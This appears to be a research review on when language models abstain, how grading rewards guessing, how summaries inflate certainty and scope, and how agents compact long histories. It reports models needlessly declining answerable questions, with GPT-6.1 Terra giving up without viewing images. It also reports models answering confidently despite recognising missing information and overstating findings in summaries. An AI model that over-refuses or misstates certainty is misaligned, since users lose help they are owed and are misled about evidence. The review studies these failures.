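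The newest models look better in *EarthRecord* (2026), which asks about changes to land and has models examine satellite images with software tools. Each model made three attempts at each of twelve questions that lacked enough evidence to answer, and was allowed to say so. Ten models said so in at least 30 of the 36 runs, Kimi K2.5 in 20, and Gemini 3 Flash in five.

But some models of the same generation declined far too often. On questions that required recognising something in an image, GPT-6.1 Terra abstained in 42.9% of runs although an answer was available, and such runs mostly ended without the model viewing an image. It declined 28 of these questions on all three attempts, while Claude Opus 5.5 answered 15 of those 28 correctly every time. Twelve questions about satellite images can't establish how these models handle retrieved passages, but they show that a high abstention rate may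 come from giving up early.

### What reasoning training does to abstention

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on a wider range of unanswerable questions, using 20 datasets. Some questions have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and some concern events after a model's training. Questions with a missing detail are the closest to the case of an insufficient passage. For example, a user says that a vet prescribed 5 mg of a drug per kilogram and asks how much to give the dog, without giving its weight. The researchers made more of these by deleting everything before the final question in maths and science problems.

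Larger models were no better at recognising such questions. Llama models with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters abstained about equally often when they should have.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, with the ordinary models they were made from, to isolate the effect of reasoning training. The training reduced correct abstention by 24% on average, even in maths and science, the subjects it was meant to improve. The reasoning models sometimes invented a missing detail, although writing out the steps could have given them a chance to notice that it was missing. When one of them, s1.1, was allowed to reason for longer, it answered more of the answerable problems correctly, but its abstention did not change on one dataset and got worse on another.

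The damage isn't universal. Varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results, and in RefusalBench, up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning changed Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy at declining by less than one percentage point. Both studies used models that are now at least a year old, but their results still make it unsafe to assume that a model will notice a gap because it reasons for longer.

### Confidence with useless and useful passages

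Passages affect a model's confidence as well as its decision to answer. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) varied the mix of useful and useless passages for simple factual questions. They used Llama for English questions and Qwen for Chinese ones, mostly in versions with about 7 billion parameters. Each model answered every question sixteen times, and agreement among its responses was one measure of its confidence. The table shows the resulting Brier scores (lower is better), excluding refusals.

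| Passages supplied | Llama, English | Qwen, Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.127 | 0.250 |
| Ten useless | 0.192 | 0.261 |
| One useful, nine useless | 0.026 | 0.078 |
| One useful, nineteen useless | 0.028 | 0.075 |

Calibration was worst when none of the retrieved passages was useful. A single useful passage improved it sharply, even when the other nineteen were useless. The useless passages were hard to dismiss because the researchers had chosen ones that resembled the question in wording and meaning.

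Much of the improvement could come from the models answering more questions correctly rather than getting better at judging their own answers. A model that is fully confident in every answer gets a Brier score of 0.03 if it is right 97% of the time. The harm from useless passages depends on how confidence is measured. With one prompt that asked Llama to state its confidence as a number, its score improved from 0.445 with no passages to 0.139 with ten useless ones.

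The effect on Qwen's answers was clearer. Zhou and colleagues selected the questions Qwen could usually answer from parametric knowledge. With no passages, it answered 78% of these correctly and declined none. With ten useless passages, it declined 36%, answered 50% wrongly and answered about 14% correctly. The irrelevant text caused both unnecessary refusals and new errors.

### Do topical passages prompt an answer?

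Passages on the right topic may make a model more inclined to answer, which would explain some unsupported answers, but the evidence is mixed. The fall in abstention and Gemma's rise in wrong answers both fit this explanation. However, when Joren and colleagues gave passages to Llama 3.1 8B, most of the lost abstentions became correct answers. On Musique, abstention fell from 76.4% to 53.6%, while correct answers rose by 16.8 percentage points and wrong ones by 6.0. On HotpotQA, wrong answers fell slightly. In Zhou and colleagues' test, useless passages raised the share of all questions that Qwen declined from about 3% to 36%.

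The models may have changed in different directions because they started from different rates of declining. A model that declines nearly every question when it has no source can only become more willing to answer, whereas Qwen had almost never declined.

*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) tests this more directly. Three small models had to choose between "answer" and "abstain" for the same questions with different passages, and were told to abstain if the information was insufficient. When all five passages were highly ranked search results that were on topic but lacked the answer, the models answered at most 3% of the time.

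Setiawan then took a passage that did contain the answer and replaced the answer with a false one, for instance changing the singer Tami Lynn's name to Anne Archer. With the altered passage among four useless ones, the models answered 41.6% of the questions, and 63% of their answers repeated the false name. Under Joren and colleagues' definition, the altered context is sufficient because it contains a plausible answer, so an instruction to check for sufficiency gives a model no reason to reject it. The results suggest that a candidate of the right kind, such as a name when the question asks who, leads these models to answer, and a passage on the right topic may well contain one.

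### Filling gaps from parametric knowledge

A second explanation is that models treat supplied text as an addition to what they know, and fill in whatever it lacks. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) tested this with three-part questions and reference material that often covered only some of the parts. In one case, the material said that a visa applicant must pay a health surcharge and that family members have the same entitlement as the applicant, but it didn't say what the surcharge covers. A model could easily infer that healthcare is free for the whole family once the surcharge is paid.

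Mohammadi ran 30 such cases five times each on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B. When the prompt only introduced the material as reference, the models made unsupported claims about 71% and 90% of the parts the material didn't cover. Instructing them to answer only from the material and to say when it didn't cover something reduced these rates to 0% and 6%. A stricter judge found more unsupported claims, but the rates still fell from 85% and 93% to 2% and 9%.

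So these models could hold back, but mostly didn't unless told to. Their default isn't plainly wrong, since the original prompt didn't rule out outside knowledge and many users would welcome it, but the reader can't tell which sentences came from the material. The instruction to hold back also made Llama withhold 7% of the answers that the material did contain, and both models still overstated some of what they had read. For example, "most programmes require 6.5" became a flat statement that the score needed is 6.5.

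Adding one sentence to the prompt is unlikely to fully solve the problem. Joren and colleagues also told their models to rely solely on the search results, and the models still gave many wrong answers. Mohammadi's cases were short and came from one author, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored so close to perfect after the instruction that the cases could not reveal its remaining weaknesses.

### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

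A model might fail to abstain because it doesn't detect that information is missing, or because it detects the gap and answers anyway. Several studies suggest the second explanation. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models often expressed doubt in their intermediate steps and then gave a definite final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) concludes that such models can internally recognise whether a problem is solvable but don't abstain when it isn't. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) describes the same pattern in newer models, which may recognise that a question lacks information and still give a definite answer.

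Similar evidence comes from a model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. Luo, He and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Pass Once*, averaged the hidden states of a Qwen model over contexts that contained the answer, did the same for contexts that did not, and took the difference. A new context's position along that difference predicted, with an accuracy of 0.83, whether the context contained the answer. On datasets the researchers had not used to fit it, the method lost less than three percentage points on average. It still did better than asking the model whether its context was enough, so the model's answers did not make full use of the information in its hidden states.

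### Grading that rewards guessing

When a model has some sign that evidence is missing but answers anyway, the cause may be what its training and testing reward. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that common tests reward guessing. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing therefore never scores worse than declining, and a model with a 20% chance of being right expects 0.2 points from a guess.

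A penalty for errors changes this. Suppose a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is the confidence that the test-setter wants before a model answers. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, its expected score for answering is

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

The expected score is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 75%, the model loses three points for an error, so the guess with a 20% chance of being correct now has an expected score of −2.2, and the model does better to decline.

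Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most. They point out that ordinary grading still rewards guessing when a model can use retrieval but its search finds no convincing answer.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of this work, compares two OpenAI models on short factual questions. One, o4-mini, answers almost every question and gets over three-quarters wrong. The other, GPT-5-mini, often declines to answer and makes far fewer errors, but its accuracy, the figure that rankings usually report, is slightly lower.

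This shows that the incentive exists, but not how much of a model's behaviour it causes. AbstentionBench offers some evidence on that. Kirichenko and colleagues tested an openly documented model, Tülu 3, after each stage of its training. Abstention got worse after the stage that rewarded the model for verifiably correct answers. It had also fallen earlier, but only for questions with missing details. They think such questions may have been scarce in the training examples. Rewards for correct answers are therefore probably one of several causes.

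Telling a model the penalty for errors reduces overconfident answering but doesn't eliminate it. Kalai and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 factual questions with the scoring rule stated in the prompt. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but when it was three or nine points per error, all four scored below zero and would have done better by declining every question.

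OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. The *EarthRecord* results fit this, with models' abstentions ranging from five to 30 or more in 36 runs. Developers all face much the same public benchmarks, yet some models abstain often, so benchmark grading doesn't seem to force a model to guess.

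## How summaries overstate certainty and scope

A summary can mislead a model even when no information appears to be missing. If a paper leaves a question open but its summary states an answer, the summary counts as sufficient context, and a model that repeats the answer is faithful to the text it received. The person or other model that shortened the paper introduced the unsupported claim.

### Scope and certainty

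A hypothetical study reports that "the drug may have lowered blood pressure in these patients." A careless summary can widen the finding's scope (the range of people, places and times it covers), make it sound more certain, or both.

| | Same certainty | Higher certainty |
|---|---|---|
| **Same scope** | The drug may have lowered blood pressure in these patients. | The drug lowered blood pressure in these patients. |
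| **Wider scope** | The drug may lower blood pressure in patients. | The drug lowers blood pressure in patients. |

Dropping "these" and switching to the present tense turns a result about the people in one trial into a statement about patients in general. Dropping "may" turns a possible effect into an established one. "The drug lowers blood pressure in patients" has both changes but keeps every noun in the original, so software that compared the names, numbers and topics in the two versions would find nothing missing. The new sentence might be true, but the original finding doesn't support it.

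A summary can also broaden a finding's scope while making it sound less certain. *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (Wührl, Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes a paper that found a correlation between fathers' conversations with adolescents about weight and unhealthy dieting. According to a popular report of the finding, parents who talk to kids about their weight could cause eating disorders. The report replaced fathers with parents, adolescents with kids, and correlation with causation, but the word "could" made the claim less certain than the original.

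### Wider scope in summaries of research

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) measured the scope of claims in 4,900 summaries from ten models, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 2 to ChatGPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models summarised 200 abstracts from leading medical and general science journals, and some also summarised 100 full medical articles.

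Two coders marked a text as generalised if its statements of results had at least one of three features:

- a generic, which is an unquantified statement about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective"
- the present tense, where a past-tense result would refer only to the people studied
- a recommendation to act on the result

A third coder applied the same rules to 100 texts without knowing where each came from. Agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.79 to 0.95 (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement).

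One abstract reported that among patients having a hip or knee replaced for osteoarthritis, aspirin resulted in more symptomatic blood clots within 90 days than enoxaparin. LLaMA 3.3 70B wrote that enoxaparin "is more effective than aspirin" at preventing clots after these operations. It left out the 90-day period and the osteoarthritis, and presented the study's result as a general fact about the two drugs.

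Peters and Chin-Yee also had summaries of the full articles written by medical experts for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they generalised. The odds of a summary containing a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models as for the experts (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the models did not generalise 4.85 times as often. If 30% of the experts' summaries generalised, for example, about 68% of the models' summaries would.

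That ratio is an average across very different systems. Compared with the same expert summaries, it was about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. The Claude models were not part of this comparison, but they did well on the abstracts. The table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts, and how many of their summaries, contained a generalised conclusion. For the summaries in the last column, the prompt also included an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

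| Text | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | not tested |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 2 | 19 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |

Asking for accuracy made every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet generalise more. Across the whole study, it nearly doubled the odds of generalising (odds ratio 1.90). Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people thinking of a pink elephant after being told not to, though they didn't test the idea. A simpler possibility is that the instruction didn't indicate that tense and quantifiers mattered. "Enoxaparin is more effective" doesn't look inaccurate unless someone is checking tense and quantifiers.

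Peters and Chin-Yee coded the summaries strictly, and some of the overgeneralizations they counted are harmless. For example, one summary says coffee "does not significantly increase" extra heartbeats, where the abstract used the past tense. They compared each summary with the original wording and did not judge whether the evidence would have justified a broader claim. But most models narrowed conclusions much less often than they broadened them. In its summaries of the medical abstracts, ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 conclusions and narrowed three.

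A follow-up suggests one reason for the habit. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 432 people, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 to rate one-sentence research findings on five-point scales. Psychologists rated generics such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events" as applying less broadly than laypeople did, by about 0.3 points, and biomedical researchers by about 0.5. Both models rated them as applying more broadly than laypeople did, ChatGPT-5 by about 0.3 points and DeepSeek by about 0.5.

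The researchers also asked people and models which wording would best report a significant result with a medium effect. Only 6% of people chose the bare generic, "XYZ is an effective treatment", while 64% preferred "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52% of the time, often because it was clear and easy for non-experts to use. DeepSeek mostly agreed with the people, although an earlier version had overgeneralised badly when writing summaries. So the wording a model chooses when asked may not match what it writes in a summary.

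### Rising certainty in rewritten text

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, studied the other change. If $c$ is the certainty a text expresses, from 0 to 1, the difference that a rewrite makes is

$$\delta = c(\text{rewrite}) - c(\text{original})$$

Certainty distortion is the share of rewrites for which $\delta$ isn't zero. A positive $\delta$ means that the rewrite sounds surer than the original.

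No instrument measures $c$ directly, so Belem and colleagues had the model GPT-5.4 mini judge which of the two texts expressed the main finding with more certainty, without telling it which was the original. It answered on a five-point scale that included "no clear difference". They ran each comparison twice with the order swapped and counted a pair as a tie if the two verdicts picked different texts.

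The judge was checked against 129 people's ratings of 240 pairs. The people agreed only weakly with each other, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge's verdicts had a correlation of 0.47 with the average human rating, while a typical person's ratings had a correlation of 0.34 with the average of everyone else's. The judge is therefore a better guide to the group's opinion than a typical member is. Because people disagree so much, a single verdict is weak evidence, but a consistent tilt in one direction across hundreds of pairs is stronger evidence, since random disagreement should push about as many verdicts up as down.

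Five models then rewrote 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, with two tasks for each source. The table gives the percentage of rewrites whose certainty increased or decreased.

| Model | Finding, paraphrased | Finding, as newspaper report | X-ray sentence, paraphrased | X-ray sentence, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
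| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. For example, one X-ray report described an area of the lung as "concerning for pneumonia", and the simplified version described it as "indicating a strong likelihood of pneumonia". But GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 70B raised and lowered certainty about equally often on the scientific findings. On the X-ray sentences, Llama lowered certainty more often than it raised it, while GPT-5.4 nano raised it three times as often as it lowered it.

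The original findings could partly explain why models raise certainty more often than they lower it, since a heavily hedged sentence has more room to become surer than to become less sure. Belem and colleagues therefore compared equally large groups of low- and high-certainty findings. Every model except GPT-5.4 nano raised certainty in 50% to 75% of the least certain findings, but the models lowered it in only 20% to 50% of the most certain ones. Shorter output didn't fully explain the tendency to raise certainty either.

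Larger models were not reliably better. When they rewrote findings as news, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 55.7%, well below Claude Haiku 4.5's 74.8%, but Gemini 3.5 Flash changed 69.5%. GPT-5.4 changed 46.1%, slightly more than the smallest model in its family. Inflation is common among these models, but most of GPT-5.4's changes lowered certainty. It raised certainty in 15.1% of rewrites, so it must have lowered it in about 31%.

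Sentence rewriting is a simpler task than summarising, where a model also chooses what to leave out. In a further test on 500 whole abstracts, certainty changed in 15% to 25% of the claims that the judge could match between the two texts. Changes were less frequent than for single sentences but much more skewed towards greater certainty, with increases 3.1 to 11.3 times as common as decreases. Belem and colleagues had not checked this version of the judge against human judgements, so the exact ratios may be inaccurate.

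### Repeated rewriting

Text often passes through several models, as when one summarises a report and another turns the summary into an email. To imitate this, Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output up to five times and compared every version with the original. With the X-ray sentences, the share that sounded more certain than the original kept growing, for example from 20% after one rewrite to 40% after five for Claude Haiku 4.5. The share that sounded less certain hardly changed, so the errors did not cancel out.

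For the scientific findings, by contrast, nearly all the change came with the first rewrite. Words that mark uncertainty were about three times as common in the X-ray sentences (4.84 per 100 words, compared with 1.54), partly because the researchers had chosen half of those sentences for having at least one. This may explain the difference, since more hedges leave more for later rewrites to weaken, but the study isn't enough to confirm it.

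Successive rewrites can change a text's facts as well as its stated certainty. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) documents gradual distortion when a model repeatedly translates a news article into another language and back.

### Comparison with human writers

People also distort findings when they report them. Wührl and colleagues had annotators with degrees in the relevant fields compare 800 findings from papers with how news stories and tweets reported them. Certainty changed in 60% of the pairs and rose in about a third. The reported version was more general in 49% of the pairs (67.4% for tweets and 42.5% for news stories).

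These figures can't be compared directly with the models', although they look as bad. Wührl and colleagues' annotators rated the certainty of each text separately and often disagreed (average kappa 0.20), so some apparent changes may just be noise in the ratings. Belem and colleagues applied their own judge to human-written news versions of the findings and detected a change in 23.9% of them, compared with 44.3% to 75.3% of the models' versions.

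This is the fairest available comparison, and it favours the human writers. But it isn't controlled, because the journalists were writing real articles, with other information and other goals. The kind of human writer also matters. The experts at *NEJM Journal Watch* stayed close to the scope of the articles they summarised, but they were writing for doctors. A university press office has more reason to exaggerate.

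### Instructions and decoding settings

Because a general request for accuracy backfired, Belem and colleagues tried more specific instructions. They first asked the models to preserve the meaning, then also to add nothing unsupported, and then also to keep the original level of certainty. With all three instructions, distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news reports. Only the instruction about certainty roughly balanced increases in certainty against decreases. But about 40% of the rewrites still expressed either more or less certainty than their originals, so someone who read only one rewrite could still be misled.

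Maida, Facciorusso and colleagues (2026), in *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses*, got a better result in a narrower setting. They wrote a short clinical case for each of 59 recommendations in guidelines on colorectal disease and asked GPT-5.2 what to do. Three specialists judged that 91.5% of the answers matched the content of the guideline, but only 74.6% matched its certainty. For weak recommendations, 33.3% of the answers matched the guideline's certainty. The model typically wrote that a doctor "should" do something that the guideline only suggested.

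Asking GPT-5.2 to consider the strength of the recommendation and the quality of the evidence, and to word its answer accordingly, raised the match on certainty to 94.9%. Unlike the request for accuracy, this request specified the property the researchers cared about. The task was also easier in one respect, since guidelines label each recommendation as strong or weak, whereas most documents express certainty only through their wording. The model answered from its own knowledge rather than from supplied text, and the specialists knew each recommendation's strength when they graded the answers.

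In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) report that models asked to correct only the grammar of human essays still changed the essays' meaning significantly. They also found that people who relied heavily on a model were nearly 70% more likely to produce an essay that took no side on the question. So a model's influence can weaken the claims in opinion writing instead of strengthening them.

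The evidence on decoding settings is contradictory. Temperature controls how randomly the software picks each token. At zero, the software always picks the most probable one, which is called greedy decoding. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at temperature zero than at 0.7, so they recommend zero for important work. But Belem and colleagues found that greedy decoding increased certainty distortion by 9% to 20%, mostly by making the text sound more certain.

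Both results may be right, because the studies used different models and measured different properties. At a temperature that keeps a summary in the past tense, a model could still favour the plain verb over the hedged one. Nobody has yet measured both scope and certainty in the same summaries at different temperatures, so neither setting is a dependable remedy.

### Why the lost qualification stays lost

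He, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*, describe systems in which one model condenses a text and another answers from the result. The original $X$ produces a summary $Z$, and the summary produces an answer $Y$:

$$X \rightarrow Z \rightarrow Y$$

The answering model receives only the summary, $Z$. If a hedged original and a firm one are both summarized as "The drug lowers blood pressure in patients", the model has the same chance of giving any particular answer in both cases, so it can't adjust its confidence to match the original.

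Suppose 50 of 100 findings are firm and 50 are hedged. A summariser states all the firm findings without hedges, but also drops the hedges from 20 of the others. The answering model then receives 70 unhedged statements, 20 of which (29%) should have been hedged. Even if the model were given this rate, it couldn't identify those 20. Hedging all 70 statements would understate the certainty of the 50 firm findings, while hedging none would overstate the certainty of the other 20.

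A model can correct for an overstated summary only if it has other information. A summary of a drug trial might still include the fact that the trial had twelve patients, or the model might have learned in training that the drug's effects are disputed. But caution based on training may not match the original document's. The same limit applies when an agent works from a summary of its own history.

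Improving the summary helps more than using a stronger answering model. On questions about patients' medical records, He and colleagues found that enlarging the summarising model from about one billion parameters to seven billion improved accuracy by 60%, while enlarging the answering model from 70 billion to 405 billion improved it by only 12%. In 30.4% of the summariser's errors, the summary had omitted details that the answer needed. The study scored whether answers were correct and didn't track hedges, but an answering model given only the summary can't recover an omitted "may" any more than it can recover an omitted dose.

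Journalists who work from press releases are in a similar position to language models that work from summaries, though journalists can usually look up the paper. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 releases from British universities with the papers behind them and the news stories that followed. It found that 81% of stories overstated a causal claim when the release had done so, compared with 18% when it had not. Press officers and journalists may both tend to exaggerate the same findings, so the releases may not have caused the whole difference.

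Models also follow the wording of a text when the text also contains evidence against it. In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used abstracts of 30 cancer trials that had found no significant effect on their main outcomes. They compared the original abstracts, which oversold the treatment, with neutral versions. Human experts rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial on a scale of 0 to 10 after reading the oversold version. The difference was larger for each of the 22 models, although the abstracts still included the statistics.

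The models also wrote plain-language summaries of both versions. When three models rated the treatments from those summaries alone, they gave scores 2.5 to 4.3 points higher if the summary came from an oversold abstract. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the three, could tell oversold abstracts from neutral ones with 97% accuracy when asked directly. The researchers tried to reduce the effect with methods such as labelling each abstract as oversold or not, and found that suitable prompts could reduce it.

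### Which hedges disappear

A study of medical videos shows that a summary can change a later judgment without sounding obviously more certain. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026) had a model classify 74 long Japanese YouTube videos as real or fake. One of the researchers had labelled 64 of them fake, meaning they contained false or misleading claims that could harm a viewer's health. The model got the full transcript, a summary by another model, passages from a retrieval system, or selected medical sentences copied word for word.

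| Text supplied | Fake videos judged real (of 64) | Real videos judged fake (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 1 | 6 |
| Copied sentences | 9 | 4 |
| Retrieved passages | 14 | 3 |
| Summary | 32 | 2 |

When the model was given summaries instead of full transcripts, it judged half of the fake videos to be real. This was partly because it answered "real" more often overall, which also corrected four of its six mistakes about real videos. But it also became worse at telling fake videos from real ones. The correlation between its verdicts and the labels, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.524 to 0.206.

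The summaries removed about four-fifths of the conversational hedges, such as the Japanese equivalents of "maybe", "kind of" and "I feel that". Formal hedges, such as "probably" and "it is considered that", became slightly more common. Words expressing certainty became rarer, as did tentative words in general, so an increase in words expressing certainty can't explain the errors. Emotional and social language also declined, while technical and institutional terms made up a larger share of the text. Wake and colleagues suggest that the summaries made a rambling speaker come across as a coherent, authoritative source.

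This explanation fits the word counts, but the researchers didn't test it by putting the hedges back and classifying the videos again. The study also used only ten real videos, and the summaries came from a small model released in 2024.

Copying sentences instead of rewriting them left the hedges almost unchanged and did the least damage of the three shortened forms. But in eight transcripts that the researchers checked by hand, the copied sentences included only 23% of the medically relevant ones.

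## What is lost when a long history is shortened

Many language models now run inside agents, which are programs that call a model repeatedly and carry out the actions it outputs. A coding agent can read hundreds of files and run hundreds of commands in an afternoon, and the model rereads all of that history at every step. When the history gets too long, the agent replaces it with a shorter version. The model then can't use anything the shorter version left out unless the agent finds it again.

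### Compaction step by step

*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes a short session with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user asks Codex to fix an error in main.py. Codex sends the model the request, its standing instructions and a list of tools. The model returns a command to read the file, and Codex runs it and adds the contents to the history. In the next two calls, the model returns an edit and then a command to run the tests. The test output is very long and pushes the history over a limit, which triggers compaction.

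The limit at which a history is shortened is usually a little below the full context window. *Compaction*, a document on the UK AI Security Institute's agent-testing software, gives a default of 90%, or 900,000 tokens for a model with a million-token window.

The software then prompts a model, usually the one doing the task, to summarize the history. Anthropic asks the model in its standard prompt to "write down anything that would be helpful, including the state, next steps, learnings". The prompt in OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, has fixed headings, including the goal, the user's constraints and preferences, the progress so far and the next steps. In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) collected 29 such prompts from widely used agents and found that 21 call for decisions or next steps as well as a record of events.

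The summary replaces the history, but the standing instructions stay, and some systems also keep the latest exchange. The institute's software keeps the user's original request word for word. In OpenCode, another coding agent, the summary replaces the request too, so a rule in the request survives only if the summary repeats it.

Most agents still store the complete history, but going back to it for every question would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that having Claude Fable 5 turn 800,000 tokens of history into a 100,000-token summary costs $13 and takes about 26 minutes. Agents therefore work from the summary, and the next compaction summarises it along with whatever has happened since. Codex displays a warning that "long threads and multiple compactions can cause the model to be less accurate".

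### Truncation and cleared tool results

Truncation is simpler because the software deletes messages without rewriting any. The institute's version always keeps the standing instructions and the original request, and keeps 80% of the conversation by default. The remaining messages are unchanged, but a decision made in a deleted message is lost.

Min and Chen compared summarising an agent's history with truncating it, using 168 tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated phone and office apps. The agent, GPT-5.6 Luna, completed 84.1% of the tasks with the complete history, 76.8% with summaries and 53.2% with only the most recent history. Truncation did little harm on the easy tasks, but it cut success on the hard ones from 69.8% to 18.5%. It also raised the average number of steps per task from 12 to 30, presumably because the agent kept repeating work it had already done. The comparison somewhat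 favours summaries, because the truncated histories peaked at about 7,100 tokens and the summarised ones at about 9,600.

An agent can also clear old tool results, such as the contents of files it read an hour ago, while keeping a record of each call. The institute's software keeps the three most recent results by default. OpenCode replaces the deleted text with a short note marking the result as cleared. Such a note gives clearing an advantage over summarizing. AbsenceBench found that models notice missing text better when a placeholder marks the gap, and an agent that sees the note can run the same command again.

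### Why accuracy can fall before the window is full

Agents often shorten a history well before they have to, because accuracy falls as the token count grows, an effect called context rot. Tirmazi and colleagues use the term "effective context window" for the length at which quality drops too far, which can be much smaller than the advertised window. One known cause of this decline is that models make poor use of information in the middle of a long text.

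Earlier turns can also lower accuracy when the history is very short. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) tested two open models on Lost-in-Conversation, a benchmark of multi-turn conversations whose full histories averaged only 1,000 to 1,100 tokens. Replacing them with selected extracts of fewer than 100 tokens raised accuracy by 19.8 points for one model and 41.2 for the other. A likely cause is that models tend to settle on an answer too early in a conversation, and the extracts may have removed those early attempts. The full histories were too short to crowd the context window. On long coding sessions, the same method gained only 4.1 and 0.8 points over the full history.

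Other models can use almost the whole window if the task is simple enough, so no single percentage of the window marks where accuracy starts to fall. In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 up to 7,000 invented facts about drugs, filling 97.5% of its 200,000-token window, and asked for single values. The model was right 99% to 100% of the time at every size. GPT-4o, an older model, got none right at 3,000 facts. Each question named the drug, the target and the type of test, so exactly one line matched. A question that depends on several vaguely worded passages would be much harder.

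### A summary written before the question

If a summary leaves out a hedge or a detail such as a time limit, a model can't recover it from the summary. *KVMem* (2026) points out that a lossy summary therefore can't guarantee an answer unless the summariser knows the questions in advance.

Tirmazi and colleagues made the argument quantitative. In their model, a summariser turns a history $X$ into a message of at most $B$ bits, and a reader must then answer a question $q$ from the message alone. The summariser doesn't know the question when writing the message, and whoever chooses the question hasn't seen the message.

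Computer scientists have studied this problem for decades under the name of one-way communication. Alice holds some data, Bob holds a question about it, and Alice may send Bob one message. Bob can't write back to say what he needs. For a given problem $\Pi$, the one-way communication complexity $R^{\rightarrow}_{\varepsilon}(\Pi)$ is the length of the shortest message that lets Bob answer with an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$. The theorem is that this equals the smallest budget for a summary:

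$$B_{\min}(\varepsilon) = R^{\rightarrow}_{\varepsilon}(\Pi)$$

Any rule Alice uses to write her message is also a rule for summarising, and any rule Bob uses to answer is also a rule for reading the summary. Each pair of rules has the same message length and the same errors either way, so the two minimums are equal.

Known results about communication apply to compaction. For example, suppose an agent has recorded which outside software packages a project uses. Later the user supplies a list of packages with known security flaws and asks whether the project uses any of them. Since the list could name any package, the whole record must be exactly recoverable from the summary. That takes about as many bits as storing the record uncompressed, and better language models cannot reduce that number.

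For other questions, a clever encoding can save a lot of space. Suppose there are 1,024 possible items, each with a 10-bit name, and the question is which of them are present. Using one yes-or-no bit per item takes 1,024 bits. Truncation can only keep or drop whole items, so it needs 10,240 bits if every item is present. A rewritten summary can therefore, in principle, do much better than truncation in the same space.

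The theorem proves that some short message would work in principle, but not that a language model can write that message or read it back. A lower bound, by contrast, holds for every possible summariser. The theorem also doesn't cover a questioner who reads the summary first and then asks about something it omits.

### Fifteen thousand web addresses

One of the simplest questions about a history is whether an item appeared in it. If the answer may be a false "yes" at a rate of $\varepsilon$ but never a false "no", a record of $N$ arbitrary items needs at least $N\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits in the worst case. For 15,000 items and a 1% false-positive rate, that comes to

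$$15{,}000 \times \log_2 100 \approx 99{,}700 \text{ bits} \approx 12.5 \text{ kilobytes}$$

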